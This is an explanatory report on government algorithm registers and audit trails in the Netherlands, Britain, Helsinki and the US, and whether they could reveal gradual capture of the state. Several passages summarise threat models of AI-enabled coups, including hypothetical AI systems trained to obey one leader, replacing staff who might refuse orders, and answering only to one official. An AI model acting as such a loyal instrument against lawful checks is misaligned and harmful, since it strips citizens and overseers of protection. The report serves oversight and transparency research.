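# Audit trails and public registers of government algorithms: could they reveal a gradual capture of the state?

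## What are algorithm registers and audit trails, and what is gradual capture?

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that a government body uses, with a description of each. Some governments call theirs an AI register or an AI inventory. Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities to publish one, in September 2020. Britain launched a common standard for such descriptions in 2021, and the Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. By 2024 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

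Governments publish algorithm registers so that citizens can see which programs help make decisions about them. Some researchers fear that a small group could use AI to take control of the state step by step, and they hope that detailed records of government AI would let someone notice in time.

A log is a record that a system automatically makes of events such as a query, an output or a change of settings. It normally stays with the agency or the supplier. An audit trail is the set of logs and documents from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. The literature does not always distinguish logs from registers. For example, Murad (2021), quoted by Peljto and colleagues, defines a register as "a log of algorithmic decision making systems", where "log" just means a list.

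### One system, two records

An invented example shows the difference. A city uses a program to check applications for housing benefit. The program gives each application a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that it contains an error or a fraud. If the score is above a threshold of 0.70, the application goes to an investigator; otherwise the city pays. The city's public register has this entry:

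| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Housing Benefit Check |
| Responsible body | Department of Income Support |
| Purpose | To find applications that need a closer look before payment |
| Data | Application form, income records, earlier claims |
| Human involvement | An investigator reviews every application that the program selects |
| Supplier | A private software company |
| Status | In use |

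The program's log, which only the department and the supplier can read, gains a line with every decision. Three of its lines might run as follows:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:14 | Score | Application 20817: 0.61, payment |
| 3 March, 22:47 | Change of setting | Threshold from 0.70 to 0.55, account admin-02 |
| 4 March, 09:31 | Score | Application 20911: 0.61, investigation |

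Two applicants with the same score were treated differently a day apart because, as the middle line shows, someone using the account admin-02 had lowered the threshold. The register entry did not have to change, since it was as accurate on 4 March as on 3 March. To learn who was using the account, whether that person had the authority to lower the threshold, and why they did so, an outsider would need the list of account holders, the department's rules and any memo ordering the change. The log and these documents together form an audit trail.

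The fields in the invented entry are typical. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' fields into 23 kinds. The registers shared a core of basic descriptive fields but rarely had fields for appeals, risks, legal bases or outside evaluation. Das and Guha distinguish two reasons why information may be missing. In a structural omission, the register has no field for it, as with the threshold above. In a reporting omission, the field exists but the agency left it empty, as if the city had not named its supplier. Officials can fix a reporting omission by filling in the form more diligently, but fixing a structural omission requires redesigning the form.

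A department typically writes a register entry once and revises it when it chooses to or a rule requires it. The United States comes closer to a repeated record, since federal agencies answer a questionnaire about their AI uses for each new release of the federal inventory. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed the same uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases and found that each release overwrites the last. The 2024 file had no identifying numbers, so the researchers had to match entries largely by title and description. They found 1,332 matches between the 2,133 entries of 2024 and the 3,611 entries of 2025. Even after an outsider has matched the entries, three yearly snapshots provide far less detail than a record with one line per decision.

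### Sudden seizure and gradual capture

A sudden seizure of the state, such as a coup, takes days or weeks. In a gradual capture, a small group slowly takes control of state functions through steps that each look ordinary or lawful.

*How to Lose Your Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) makes a similar distinction for whole democracies. "Authoritarian reversion" is a rapid and complete collapse, most often through a military coup or emergency powers, as in Weimar Germany. "Constitutional retrogression" is a slow decay of competitive elections, the rights to speech and association, and the rule of law, all at roughly the same time. It usually ends in a hybrid regime that still holds elections. The paper's main examples are Hungary, Poland and Venezuela. Gradual capture is a narrower idea in that it concerns the state's administration and can begin while elections remain fair.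 It is also wider, because the small group need not be the government of the day and could be a security service or a supplier.

Most shifts away from democracy seem to be gradual. In Just Security's *The U.S. Constitution and the Risk of Democratic Backsliding*, Huq and Ginsburg cite a study that found 53 such shifts between 1974 and 2008, 48 of them incremental. But the study doesn't concern software, and it may measure how far countries fell as much as how fast, because "incremental" there contrasts with "absolute".

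Gradual capture is hard to stop because each step, taken alone, gives those who could block it too little reason to do so. A court rules on the law before it, a parliament votes on this year's budget, and an official signs or refuses to sign one order. A coup, by contrast, gives everyone a reason to resist at once. Huq and Ginsburg conclude that only a view of the whole system can reveal the decay, since the harm lies in how the changes add up and interact.

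Continuous records are useful against gradual capture because they let someone compare, say, three years of changes to a system instead of seeing only one. They would probably come too late to help against a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to the misuse of AI models. Someone using a model to gather power may, in any one session, ask for help that looks just like lawful lobbying, and the pattern may emerge only over many sessions. The report therefore recommends that AI developers log activity and review it afterwards, together with information about each user's role. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, calls for comprehensive logging of the government's own use.

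Even a perfect record would leave room for argument. Huq and Ginsburg use the New Deal as a test case. It is well known that Franklin Roosevelt broke the unwritten two-term limit, tried to pack the Supreme Court and created programmes whose beneficiaries had reason to support his party, but people could still disagree about whether this was a retrogression. Huq and Ginsburg do not call it one, because they see little evidence that electoral competition suffered.

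### How AI could make capture easier

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay, ask for the order in writing, or talk to a journalist. According to Forethought's policy post, several South Korean military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 and probably prevented something worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats this reluctance as one of the most important checks on power in history, and its main concern is that AI could remove it. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and civil servants, and their makers train them to obey one leader, that leader no longer needs the people who might have refused. The report identifies bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, as the worst place for this to happen.

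A second effect is greater government capacity. Governments have many legal powers that they never fully use, because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, either in general or only against chosen people. This would require no new law, so it is a good example of a step that looks lawful.

Forethought expects strong pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in government and the military, and does not claim that they will be loyal to leaders by default. But it fears that leaders will push for loyalty and sometimes get it, that a war or a pandemic will cut scrutiny short, and that designers will struggle to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. The argument also concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration, which Forethought described in April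 2025 as far beyond the systems of that time. Part of the argument applies to much simpler systems, though, because a basic scoring program can already replace the judgement of a clerk who would once have hesitated over a family's file.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry that involves no plotter. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, police and soldiers, and as the officials and judges who apply the law. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped to push states towards public schooling and wider political rights. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to serve them. The paper's example is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and is under less pressure to listen. AI could put many states in that position. Tax would come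 from the profits of AI systems, machines would do much of the policing, and software would draft and interpret the law. Each agency that adopted AI would have a sensible motive, such as cutting costs or competing with a rival country.

The two accounts fit together, though neither quite spells out how. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process in which no one sets out to seize power and, in its worst cases, no human group ends up in charge. That process is not capture by itself, but it would make capture easier, because a small group would need the cooperation of fewer people. Both works argue about the future, and neither documents a state where this process has already run its course. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the loss of human influence is hard to measure, and they suggest some indicators to try, including the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes,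 policy-making and the security services.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, takes the danger very seriously, but its article *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges that competition between AI companies could spread capabilities widely and that AI could make government more transparent. Forethought adds that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they automatically produce a written record of their work that other AI systems can search. An official who quietly stalls leaves no such record, and neither does the superior who pressures him. Whether automation makes government more or less transparent may depend a good deal on who keeps these records and who is allowed to read them.

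### Six signs of capture

None of these works gives a checklist that an outsider could use to check a register or a log. The six signs below are this report's own synthesis of the works. Each is a change that a record would have to show to reveal a capture in progress. The examples are all hypothetical, some from the literature and some from the invented city.

1. Human decision-makers disappear from a process. In one of Forethought's scenarios a popular president places AI systems throughout the executive branch, demands that they put his directives first, and replaces staff with them despite public resignations.
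2. Fewer people can change a system's instructions, thresholds or model. In another scenario the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so that one man commands work that dozens of teams used to share.
3. Officials turn a system to a new purpose. The city's benefit check, which it bought to find errors in applications, begins to score people who ask for permission to hold a demonstration.
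4. Separate agencies join their data. The city links its benefit files to police and school records, and a single query now returns most of what the state knows about a household.
5. The state comes to depend on one supplier. 80,000 Hours imagines a company that provides a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger, economic models from the council warn of collapse, and the proposal dies.
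6. Enforcement or benefits fall selectively on opponents or supporters. Huq and Ginsburg, writing for Just Security, warn of a White House that turns federal prosecutors and the tax service against its political competitors.

Each of these changes can have a legitimate explanation. A city may combine its data so that people don't have to fill in the same form repeatedly, and a ministry may stay with one supplier because changing would cost too much. The second sign is the hardest to interpret, because good security practice also limits who can alter a system's settings. One sign therefore proves little, but several together are more worrying, especially if the same few people gain from each.

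The absence of a sign also proves little. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a qualitative study of AI systems that governments use for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing, found that fragmented systems can contribute to authoritarianism just as centralised ones can, and that they escape oversight because they are decentralised. A government that never joined its databases would not show the fourth sign, but gradual capture could still be well advanced.

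## What do the Amsterdam, Helsinki and Dutch national registers record?

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020, using software from Saidot, a Finnish company whose tools help public bodies explain their AI systems. According to The Next Web, in *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, Helsinki's register began with four chatbots and a program that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam's began with an automated parking check, a program that analyses residents' complaints about public space, and an algorithm that estimates the probability that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. According to Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, this last algorithm helped the city decide which reports to investigate first.

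The eight entries left out most of what the cities were doing with AI. *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), the white paper that sets out the registers' design, reports more than thirty AI projects in the two cities, though some may not have been in use yet. Haataja, who was also Saidot's chief executive, told The Batch for its article *Transparency for smart cities* that city agencies did not have to register anything. The cities also defined AI differently. Amsterdam's definition covered software that predicts, decides or advises using data analysis, statistics or self-learning. Helsinki also included simpler programs that the public might think of as AI even if experts would not.

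### One entry, field by field

Haataja and colleagues wanted a register to document the decisions and assumptions behind a system throughout its life, until the city dismantles it. Such a register would come close to an audit trail, but most of the fields they propose describe a system at one moment. The table compares these fields with a current entry, the City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot*.

| Section | What the white paper asks for | What the parking chatbot's entry contains |
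|---|---|---|
| Overview | Goal, uses, people affected, outline of how the system works | A chatbot that answers parking questions from residents and visitors on the city's website |
| Accountability | Responsible department, contact details, suppliers | Urban Environment Division; a contact person, email address and phone number; IBM |
| Datasets | Name, content and origin of each dataset | Sample questions from city staff; conversation logs; city map data on parking meters and payment zones |
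| Data processing | Model architecture; how the city measures performance | IBM's Watson Assistant, running in a Frankfurt data centre; correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Non-discrimination | Tests for bias, accessibility, involvement of the people affected | Finnish, Swedish and English versions; no correction of spelling mistakes, which may hinder non-native speakers |
| Human oversight | How people can intervene; the skills and training they need | Staff who read feedback and conversation logs and write new discussion paths |
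| Risks | Trade-offs, level of risk, known risks and countermeasures | Wrong advice that leads to a parking fine; personal data that users type in needlessly; denial-of-service attacks |
| Explainability | Reasons for a specific outcome, if the system is highly automated and has a significant effect on people | No such section |

The city warns that bad advice from the chatbot could cost a driver money and explains how to claim the money back. It describes the measure of the chatbot's performance but gives no result. The entry has no date and no history of changes.

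The chatbot does keep a log of every question and answer. Staff read it to improve the service. After six months the city deletes it and keeps only statistics such as usage and response rates. The public can learn from the register that the log exists but can't read the log itself. This is sensible for parking questions because it protects people's privacy. But if a benefits office followed the same rule, nobody could trace a gradual capture through several years of its decisions.

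The white paper goes further than the entry on one point, because Haataja and colleagues recommend documenting a model's key features and any parameters, and publishing the source code or at least opening it to independent auditors. A threshold, like the one in the invented benefit check, is a parameter, so a register that followed this advice would have a place for it, and someone could point out the error if the threshold was outdated. Haataja and colleagues foresaw that suppliers might object on intellectual property grounds and that cities might need new contracts to get this information. They also warned that a register is not in itself a solution to harmful algorithms.

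### What became of the two city registers

Helsinki's register, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, is still online. In September 2026 it listed eight chatbots and the library system. One chatbot, which answered questions about outdoor activities, is marked as no longer in use, so someone has updated the list at least occasionally. Other text looks outdated, such as the library system's entry, which still describes the system as being in its deployment phase although the city introduced it in May 2019.

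In *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, the city says the register shows all the AI systems it currently uses and promises constant updates. The register has gained four entries in six years, and no entry mentions generative AI. Unless Helsinki has adopted very little AI since 2020, the city's description is hard to believe.

Amsterdam merged its own register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025, partly to save management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The city now has 69 entries there, more than any other municipality.

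Two entries also disappeared from the homepage of the old Amsterdam register between January and August 2021, according to *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021). One described a camera system that checked whether people kept one and a half metres apart during the pandemic, which the paper calls a form of gait recognition. The entry's page remained online for anyone who had the address, but Cath and Jansen could not find out why the city had removed the link. The city may have ended the experiment. Unless a register records removals and the reasons for them, a reader watching for signs of capture cannot tell whether a missing entry means that a system has stopped running or only that the public can no longer see it.

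### How an algorithm gets into the Dutch national register

Entries in the national register follow a common structure called the publication standard. The interior ministry's version 1.0 dates from December 2023. New entries have had to follow it since February 2024, but agencies may still edit old entries in older formats. Its fields include impact assessments, data, technical operation, supplier and source code, according to regels.overheid.nl, a government site for rules and standards.

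Agencies write their own entries. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), an editor at the agency fills in a web form, which warns of empty fields, and the entry goes online as soon as the editor releases it. The editor can start from a template written by the supplier. Suppliers that work mainly for municipalities provided the first nine templates. Templates make entries quicker to write and probably more consistent, but a municipality may end up accounting for a product in the words of the company that sold it.

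Editors can see on the form who last changed a description. Visitors can download all the entries as a spreadsheet and consult an archive of the website, which the register updates daily. A reader could compare old and new copies to see when an agency reworded a system's purpose, changed its supplier or withdrew the entry. This is better than the American federal inventory, where each release overwrites the last. However, the archive had stopped working properly at some point before March 2024. The copies also contain only what agencies chose to write, so they would not show a change of threshold that no one described.

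Before any of this, the agency has to decide whether an algorithm belongs in the register at all. It makes an inventory and sorts what it finds into four categories, which the finance ministry's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025), a letter to parliament, lists as follows:

- Category A contains high-risk systems, the AI systems to which the EU AI Act attaches its strictest duties.
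- Category B contains "impactful" algorithms, which affect a person or an organisation. The *IAMA* (2026), a Dutch method for assessing effects on human rights, takes its definition from the register's official guide and refers to direct legal effects on people.
- Category C contains algorithms that an agency publishes for other reasons. The health ministry mentions demystification and public debate.
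- Category D contains algorithms to which a ground for exemption applies.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) shows how much this sorting affects what agencies publish. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency found 38 algorithms in its inventory and published nine (one in category A, four in B and four in C). Statistics Netherlands concluded that it did not need to register any, because none of its algorithms was high-risk or directly affected anyone. The Authority for Consumers and Markets had none in A or B, but about fifty in C or D. It had published two of these and planned to publish ten to twenty more voluntarily, to show that it uses data responsibly. The ministry promised to repeat the inventory at least once a year because laws and regulations change.

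Category D matters most for gradual capture, but the letters reveal the least about it. Neither the finance ministry nor the Ministry of Economic Affairs tells parliament the grounds for exemption. The consumer authority gave one figure for C and D together, so the letter doesn't show how many of its algorithms are exempt. Exempt algorithms may still get a published entry. The inspectorate for digital infrastructure, another agency under the same ministry, expected to publish entries in both C and D in early 2026. But officials who wanted to hide a system would have good reason to put it in D, where it might at most be counted in a letter.

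Both ministries mention a check before publication, but neither mentions anyone outside the agency reviewing the text or the choice of category. The former Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy set its own quality requirements, reasoning that poor entries do little to help people understand how the government uses algorithms. According to Digital Government, the interior ministry has since asked the central government's audit service to study how consistently organisations fill in their entries. The study may improve the descriptions, but it would not necessarily uncover an algorithm that an agency had left out.

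### Growth without a legal duty

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, a rise of 40% in eleven months. The largest increase, 81, came between the November and December figures, just before a deadline for high-risk systems. The interior ministry wants the register to reach 1,600 descriptions in 2026. It would only just do so at the pace of the first months of the year, about 25 a month.

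The total number of entries is a poor guide to how much of the state's power the register covers. In June 2026 it listed 41 high-risk systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others, so more than half of the entries fell outside the two categories that matter most to citizens. A tool that blacks out names in documents and a model that selects people for investigation each count as one entry. Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch transparency group, calculated that only 2% of all impactful government algorithms had been published after the register's first two years, based on an estimate of how many exist.

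Participation is voluntary under national rules. Gemeente Beuningen (2025), a municipality, noted in its official gazette in July 2025 that participation was not yet mandatory, and in April 2026 the interior ministry still described it as a target, not a duty. The pressure to register has come from parliament through motions, which are political requests without the force of law. According to a summary by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, a 2023 motion by the MP Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government to register new high-risk algorithms, test them against human rights and report each year on every ministry's progress. In February 2025 a motion by the MP Six Dijkstra asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms as well.

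The replies show that the number of register entries varied widely between ministries. The finance ministry's organisations had 98 in June 2025. The infrastructure ministry's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025) reported three in July, all voluntary and none high-risk or impactful. The prime minister's own ministry had one, according to the *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025). Ministries had agreed to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and the infrastructure ministry promised to register all its impactful algorithms by 2026. It warned that its number of entries might change because it was increasingly using AI.

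The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI, wants government organisations to be legally required to register their algorithms. Privacy-Web reported that the authority called for this when the register had about 1,000 entries, arguing that the pioneering phase was over and that most organisations were still doing too little. It believes a complete register lets organisations and outsiders check algorithms before something goes wrong.

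The authority also said that the EU's planned database of high-risk AI could not replace a national register, because it is organized around products, which providers must register before selling them or putting them into use, rather than around how agencies use algorithms. A national register can also include simple decision rules without AI that determine who receives a benefit or has to pay one back. A separate draft bill on internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, would require more openness about algorithms that may discriminate, by prescribing a standard scientific method for testing them.

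### Floridi's case for the registers, and the reply

Within a month of the two cities announcing their registers, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them in an editorial letter, *AI as a Public Service*. *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen's reply, quotes him at length. Floridi thought that fears of killer robots were distracting people from what AI could do for a city, and that the registers would help people see AI as an ordinary utility. He acknowledged that transparency has limits as a source of trust, but argued that officials use AI better when someone might be watching, and that cities could easily add more services to the registers.

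Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, objected first that the registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done some of the worst harm. They doubted that the cities would ever add the most sensitive systems. A Dutch court had recently stopped the government from using an automated system to detect welfare fraud. The government had been so secretive about that system, they argued, that Amsterdam would probably never have listed it. Even if it had, people in the other cities that tried the system would still not have known about it.

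"Uncontentious" is a little too strong, since one of the first systems Amsterdam listed helped choose which suspected illegal rentals to investigate, but the argument does not depend on that entry. The register covered only the municipality's own systems, so a resident who took it for a full list of the algorithms used in the city would have been badly misled. It listed Amsterdam's parking-control cars but not the scanning vehicles that companies drove through the same streets, and the distance monitor but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same places.

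Later entries answer part of this charge. The tax administration, customs and the benefits service are just the sort of bodies that Cath and Jansen had in mind, especially after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. By June 2025 all three had entries in the national register, as the finance ministry reported:

| Body | High-risk systems (A) | Impactful algorithms (B) | Published entries |
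|---|---|---|---|
| Tax administration | 0 | 84 | 35 |
| Customs | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Benefits service | 0 | 26 | 5 |

These 88 entries are evidence against the prediction that sensitive bodies would stay out. A single national register also avoids the problem of one city listing a system that another hides, at least where agencies take part. But adding entries was harder than Floridi expected. The benefits service, where openness would seem most urgent, had published the least, which the ministry blamed on new algorithms and a shortage of staff. The ministry planned to publish the rest of the service's impactful algorithms by the end of 2026.

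The three bodies' zeros in the table may look odd, given how much power they have over people's money. One possible explanation is that, as the data protection authority points out, an algorithm that uses simple decision rules can seriously affect a family without legally being an AI system. In that case, a reader who looked only at category A would overlook all three bodies.

The charge about the police is harder to settle. The dashboard treats the police as a type of organisation under the justice ministry, so the national register has a category for them. But the dashboard's category totals do not show whether any entry covers predictive policing or facial recognition. Companies' own systems remain outside the register's scope, as they were in 2021.

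Cath and Jansen's deeper objection is that registration comes too late. An agency describes a system only after building and using it, so the public never gets to discuss whether the agency should have it at all. They call the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that reassure people without protecting them. They also doubt Floridi's claim about being watched, because in practice only a few overworked experts, campaigners and journalists do the watching. Yet they regard registers as a laudable first step and report that Amsterdam's own staff were aware of the limits.

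Adding more entries to the register would not resolve an objection about timing, but changing the procedure might. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one MP saw merit in sending new impactful algorithms that process personal data to parliament in advance, as well as recording them in the register. MPs could then debate a system before an agency began to use it.

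## What must British departments publish about their algorithms?

The British government, unlike the Dutch, has ordered its departments to publish descriptions of their algorithms. Departments fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the completed records all go into one repository on GOV.UK. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the standard as a response to scandals such as the one over the 2020 exam grades, when an algorithm estimated results for pupils who could not sit exams during the pandemic and favoured those at private schools.

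The government first published the standard in November 2021, but it was voluntary until 6 February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for all departments. The repository opened a month later, according to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024). Detailed rules on who must publish what came only on 17 December 2024, in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

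### Which tools need a record

The policy covers ministerial departments, non-ministerial departments such as the tax authority, and some "arm's-length bodies", which are agencies and other public bodies that work with some independence from ministers. These bodies must publish only if they provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public, so HM Prison and Probation Service has to publish but the National Infrastructure Commission probably does not.

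A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. A program that only sorts or scores cases for an official can count as a significant influence, so the invented benefit check would need a record. The duty begins when a department pilots the tool, which is still too late for the debate Cath and Jansen wanted, because the department has already built or bought it by then.

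The same technology may or may not need a record, depending on how a department uses it. The policy gives these examples:

| Technology | Needs a record | Needs no record |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Summarises comments from the public for the officials who will decide | Summarises a meeting for a civil servant |
| Text recognition | Reads paper application forms | Reads old documents for an archive |
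| Face recognition | Checks a passport applicant against a photo on file | Unlocks an official's work phone |
| Statistical model | Helps decide which patients to advise to shield from Covid | Estimates total demand for a public service |

Two of the exclusions could hide signs of capture. One is for analytical models that support broad policy-making, which the policy generally leaves out. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, a government is too frightened by a company's economic models to block the company's merger. A British department could call such models policy analysis and publish nothing about them, though the rules arguably cover them because blocking a merger is a decision about a particular organisation.

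The policy also leaves out programs that check whether records from several sources belong to the same person, for instance to clean up a database. Joining data across agencies is the fourth sign of capture, and agencies need such programs to do it. If a department used the joined data to score people, it would have to publish a record of the scoring tool but might not have to publish one for the matching program.

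As in the Netherlands, each organisation draws up its own list of tools. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in the departments, approved the scope of the standard. They therefore had a say in how much their own departments would have to publish.

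### What a record contains

The government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), explains the template with a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. A record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and gives the tool's name, a short description, a web page and a contact address. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists and campaigners, and has five parts:

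- **Owner and responsibility:** the team, the senior official accountable for the tool, the supplier, how the council chose the supplier and what data the supplier can see.
- **Description and rationale:** the tool's purpose and benefits, the process it replaces and the alternatives the council considered.
- **Decision-making:** what the tool shows to staff, how they review or override it, how often they use it, what training they need and how people can appeal.
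- **Technical specification and data:** the models and how well they perform, the datasets and who has access to them.
- **Risks:** impact assessments, known risks and what the council does about them.

The fictional algorithm makes about 3,000 decisions a year and saves five full-time employees four weeks' work. It replaces spreadsheets that depended on one employee's knowledge. School admissions staff check its recommendations and a director approves them. The council also publishes a minimum score of 0.85 on a measure of whether children of different sexes and religions are equally likely to get a preferred school.

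This is far more than Helsinki tells the public about its parking chatbot. The template also covers appeals and risks, which Das and Guha found registers rarely include. The field for the previous process is particularly useful for spotting the first sign of capture, because departments can use it to describe what people did before the software.

The guidance has no field for who may change a tool's settings, and departments need to disclose only the type of model, not its other inner workings. So the published record would leave out the benefit check's threshold unless the department volunteered it. A new version of the template in May 2025 reworded the prompts and separated the data used to develop a model from the data it uses in operation.

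According to the guidance, writing a record takes an estimated three to five hours once someone has gathered the information. The Information Commissioner's Office quotes the current clearance rules in a 2025 ruling, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*. They require approval from at least the team that runs the tool, the senior official accountable for it and the press office. In some high-profile cases a minister may have to approve the record too. The department then sends the record to the ATRS team in the Government Digital Service, which checks that the language is clear and the fields are complete but does not assess the tool.

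Press officers clear many government publications, so their role here is not suspicious in itself. But the guidance lists media scrutiny among the risks of publishing and advises departments on how to reduce it. If the people running a tool were misusing it, they would also help approve its public description.

Departments are advised, but not required, to review their records every few months. GOV.UK keeps dated copies of earlier versions, so readers can compare them, which is much harder with the American inventory. When a department stops using a tool, it must mark the record "Retired", so the tool should not vanish from the list as Amsterdam's distance monitor did.

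### What departments may withhold

The *Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* borrows its exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request information from a public body and lists the grounds for refusal. Officials are to imagine that they have written a complete record and that someone has requested it under the Act. What they publish depends on how they would answer:

| Answer to the imagined request | What the department publishes | What the public can see |
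|---|---|---|
| Release everything | The full record | Everything the template asks for |
| Release part of it | A record with some details removed or made vaguer | The tool's existence, and sometimes a note that information is missing |
| Refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists | Nothing | Nothing |

The policy expects most difficult cases to fall into the middle row. A department may fear that details would harm national security or law enforcement, reveal a supplier's secrets or help people to "game" the tool. For example, applicants who knew the benefit check's threshold could try to stay just below it. The department could reasonably refuse to publish the threshold, but then the public could not tell if someone changed it.

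In most such cases the policy advises a vaguer answer, such as the type of data a tool uses instead of the names of the datasets. If the department withholds a whole field, or wants to explain why an answer lacks detail, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" and a reason. One of its two model answers gives only "National security" as the reason. The other explains that attackers could use the information to evade the tool and endanger Britain's defences. If a department gives a vague answer without a label, the reader may not realise that it has left anything out.

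The policy is stricter about commercial secrets. It warns that using this exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the standard, and it tells departments to make their expectations clear to suppliers when they invite bids. In November 2025 Ian Murray, a minister in the science department, told Parliament that suppliers had to provide enough information for the records. His answer is republished in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The older guidance is gentler, and suggests telling a reluctant supplier that the questions are too general to expose the supplier's intellectual property. That may work with a company that wants the next contract, but a department would find it harder to insist if it could not manage without the supplier, which is the fifth sign of capture.

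When a department withholds an entire record, the public cannot see that anything is missing, because the December 2024 policy does not ask for a placeholder or a published count of withheld records. The policy calls such cases rare, but the public cannot check this. The guidance recommended that departments complete a record for internal use even when they could publish none of it, but the policy does not require them to do so. A parliamentary committee or a court might later obtain such a record.

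### Police forces, councils and the intelligence agencies

The duty to publish applies only to central government. The standard is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector, including local councils and police forces, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The government said in 2024 that it intended to extend the requirement over time.

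Some councils publish records anyway. Camden has one for RentSense, which identifies tenants falling behind on their rent. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that Sutton's record, one of ten that the government released on 28 January 2025, describes an algorithm that analyses sensor data. The repository has headings for nine councils, one for West Midlands Police and one shared by the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces. These are three of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales. If one of the other forty began using a crime-prediction program against protesters, it would not have to publish a record. British law requires police forces to keep certain logs, but the public cannot read them.

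The policy excludes MI5, MI6 and GCHQ without naming them, because it excludes every organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act. Section 23 of the Act also exempts information that these agencies supply to other public bodies, so a Home Office tool that relied on such information might not appear in full, or at all. (The policy mistakenly cites section 23 once for the commercial interests exemption, which is section 43.) Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking the role of AI in the security services as one measure of declining human influence, but the British records can't provide that measure. The Ministry of Defence does have to publish, but the national security exemption probably covers much of its work.

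### A duty without a law

The obligation to publish comes from government policy, and Parliament has not written it into law. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), Murray explained that the government enforces it through its controls on digital spending. A team seeking money for a tool covered by the standard must first commit to publishing a record. He mentioned no penalty for a team that breaks this commitment.

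Spending controls can be effective, and they apply before the team has spent anything. But they would do little about a tool that a department already runs and that needs no new money. Murray said in the same answer that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use, so the government would also struggle to notice a missing record. Eleven days earlier, when an MP asked whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government, he had pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament.

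The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, shows that a department could be late with little consequence. It published its first record on 10 February 2025, a year after the standard became mandatory. Two weeks before it published, someone had asked it under the Freedom of Information Act for a list of the tools it planned to register, its timetable, and any assessment of why it had not complied and what the consequences were. The department said it had no timetable or assessment. It had a list but refused to release it because it intended to publish the information eventually.

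The department argued that it needed to check each record before publication to avoid misleading people, and that a change in government operations had caused delays. The ICO accepted that the department meant to publish. But some of the tools were already in use, the request was only for their names, and the department had set no date. On 24 September 2025, nearly eight months after the request, the ICO ordered it to release the list within 30 days and warned that a court could treat failure to do so as contempt.

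The legal threat therefore came from the Freedom of Information Act, because the ATRS gave the requester a reason to expect a list but gave nobody the power to demand one. The Act is a useful backstop for anyone who suspects that a record is missing, but it is slow and works only if someone makes a request.

### From six records to more than a hundred

Only six tools in current use had records in February 2023, according to the Public Law Project, a British legal charity. The Government Digital Service counted 59 records in May 2025 and said it had added 53 of them in the previous twelve months, so there were six in May 2024, three months after the standard became mandatory.

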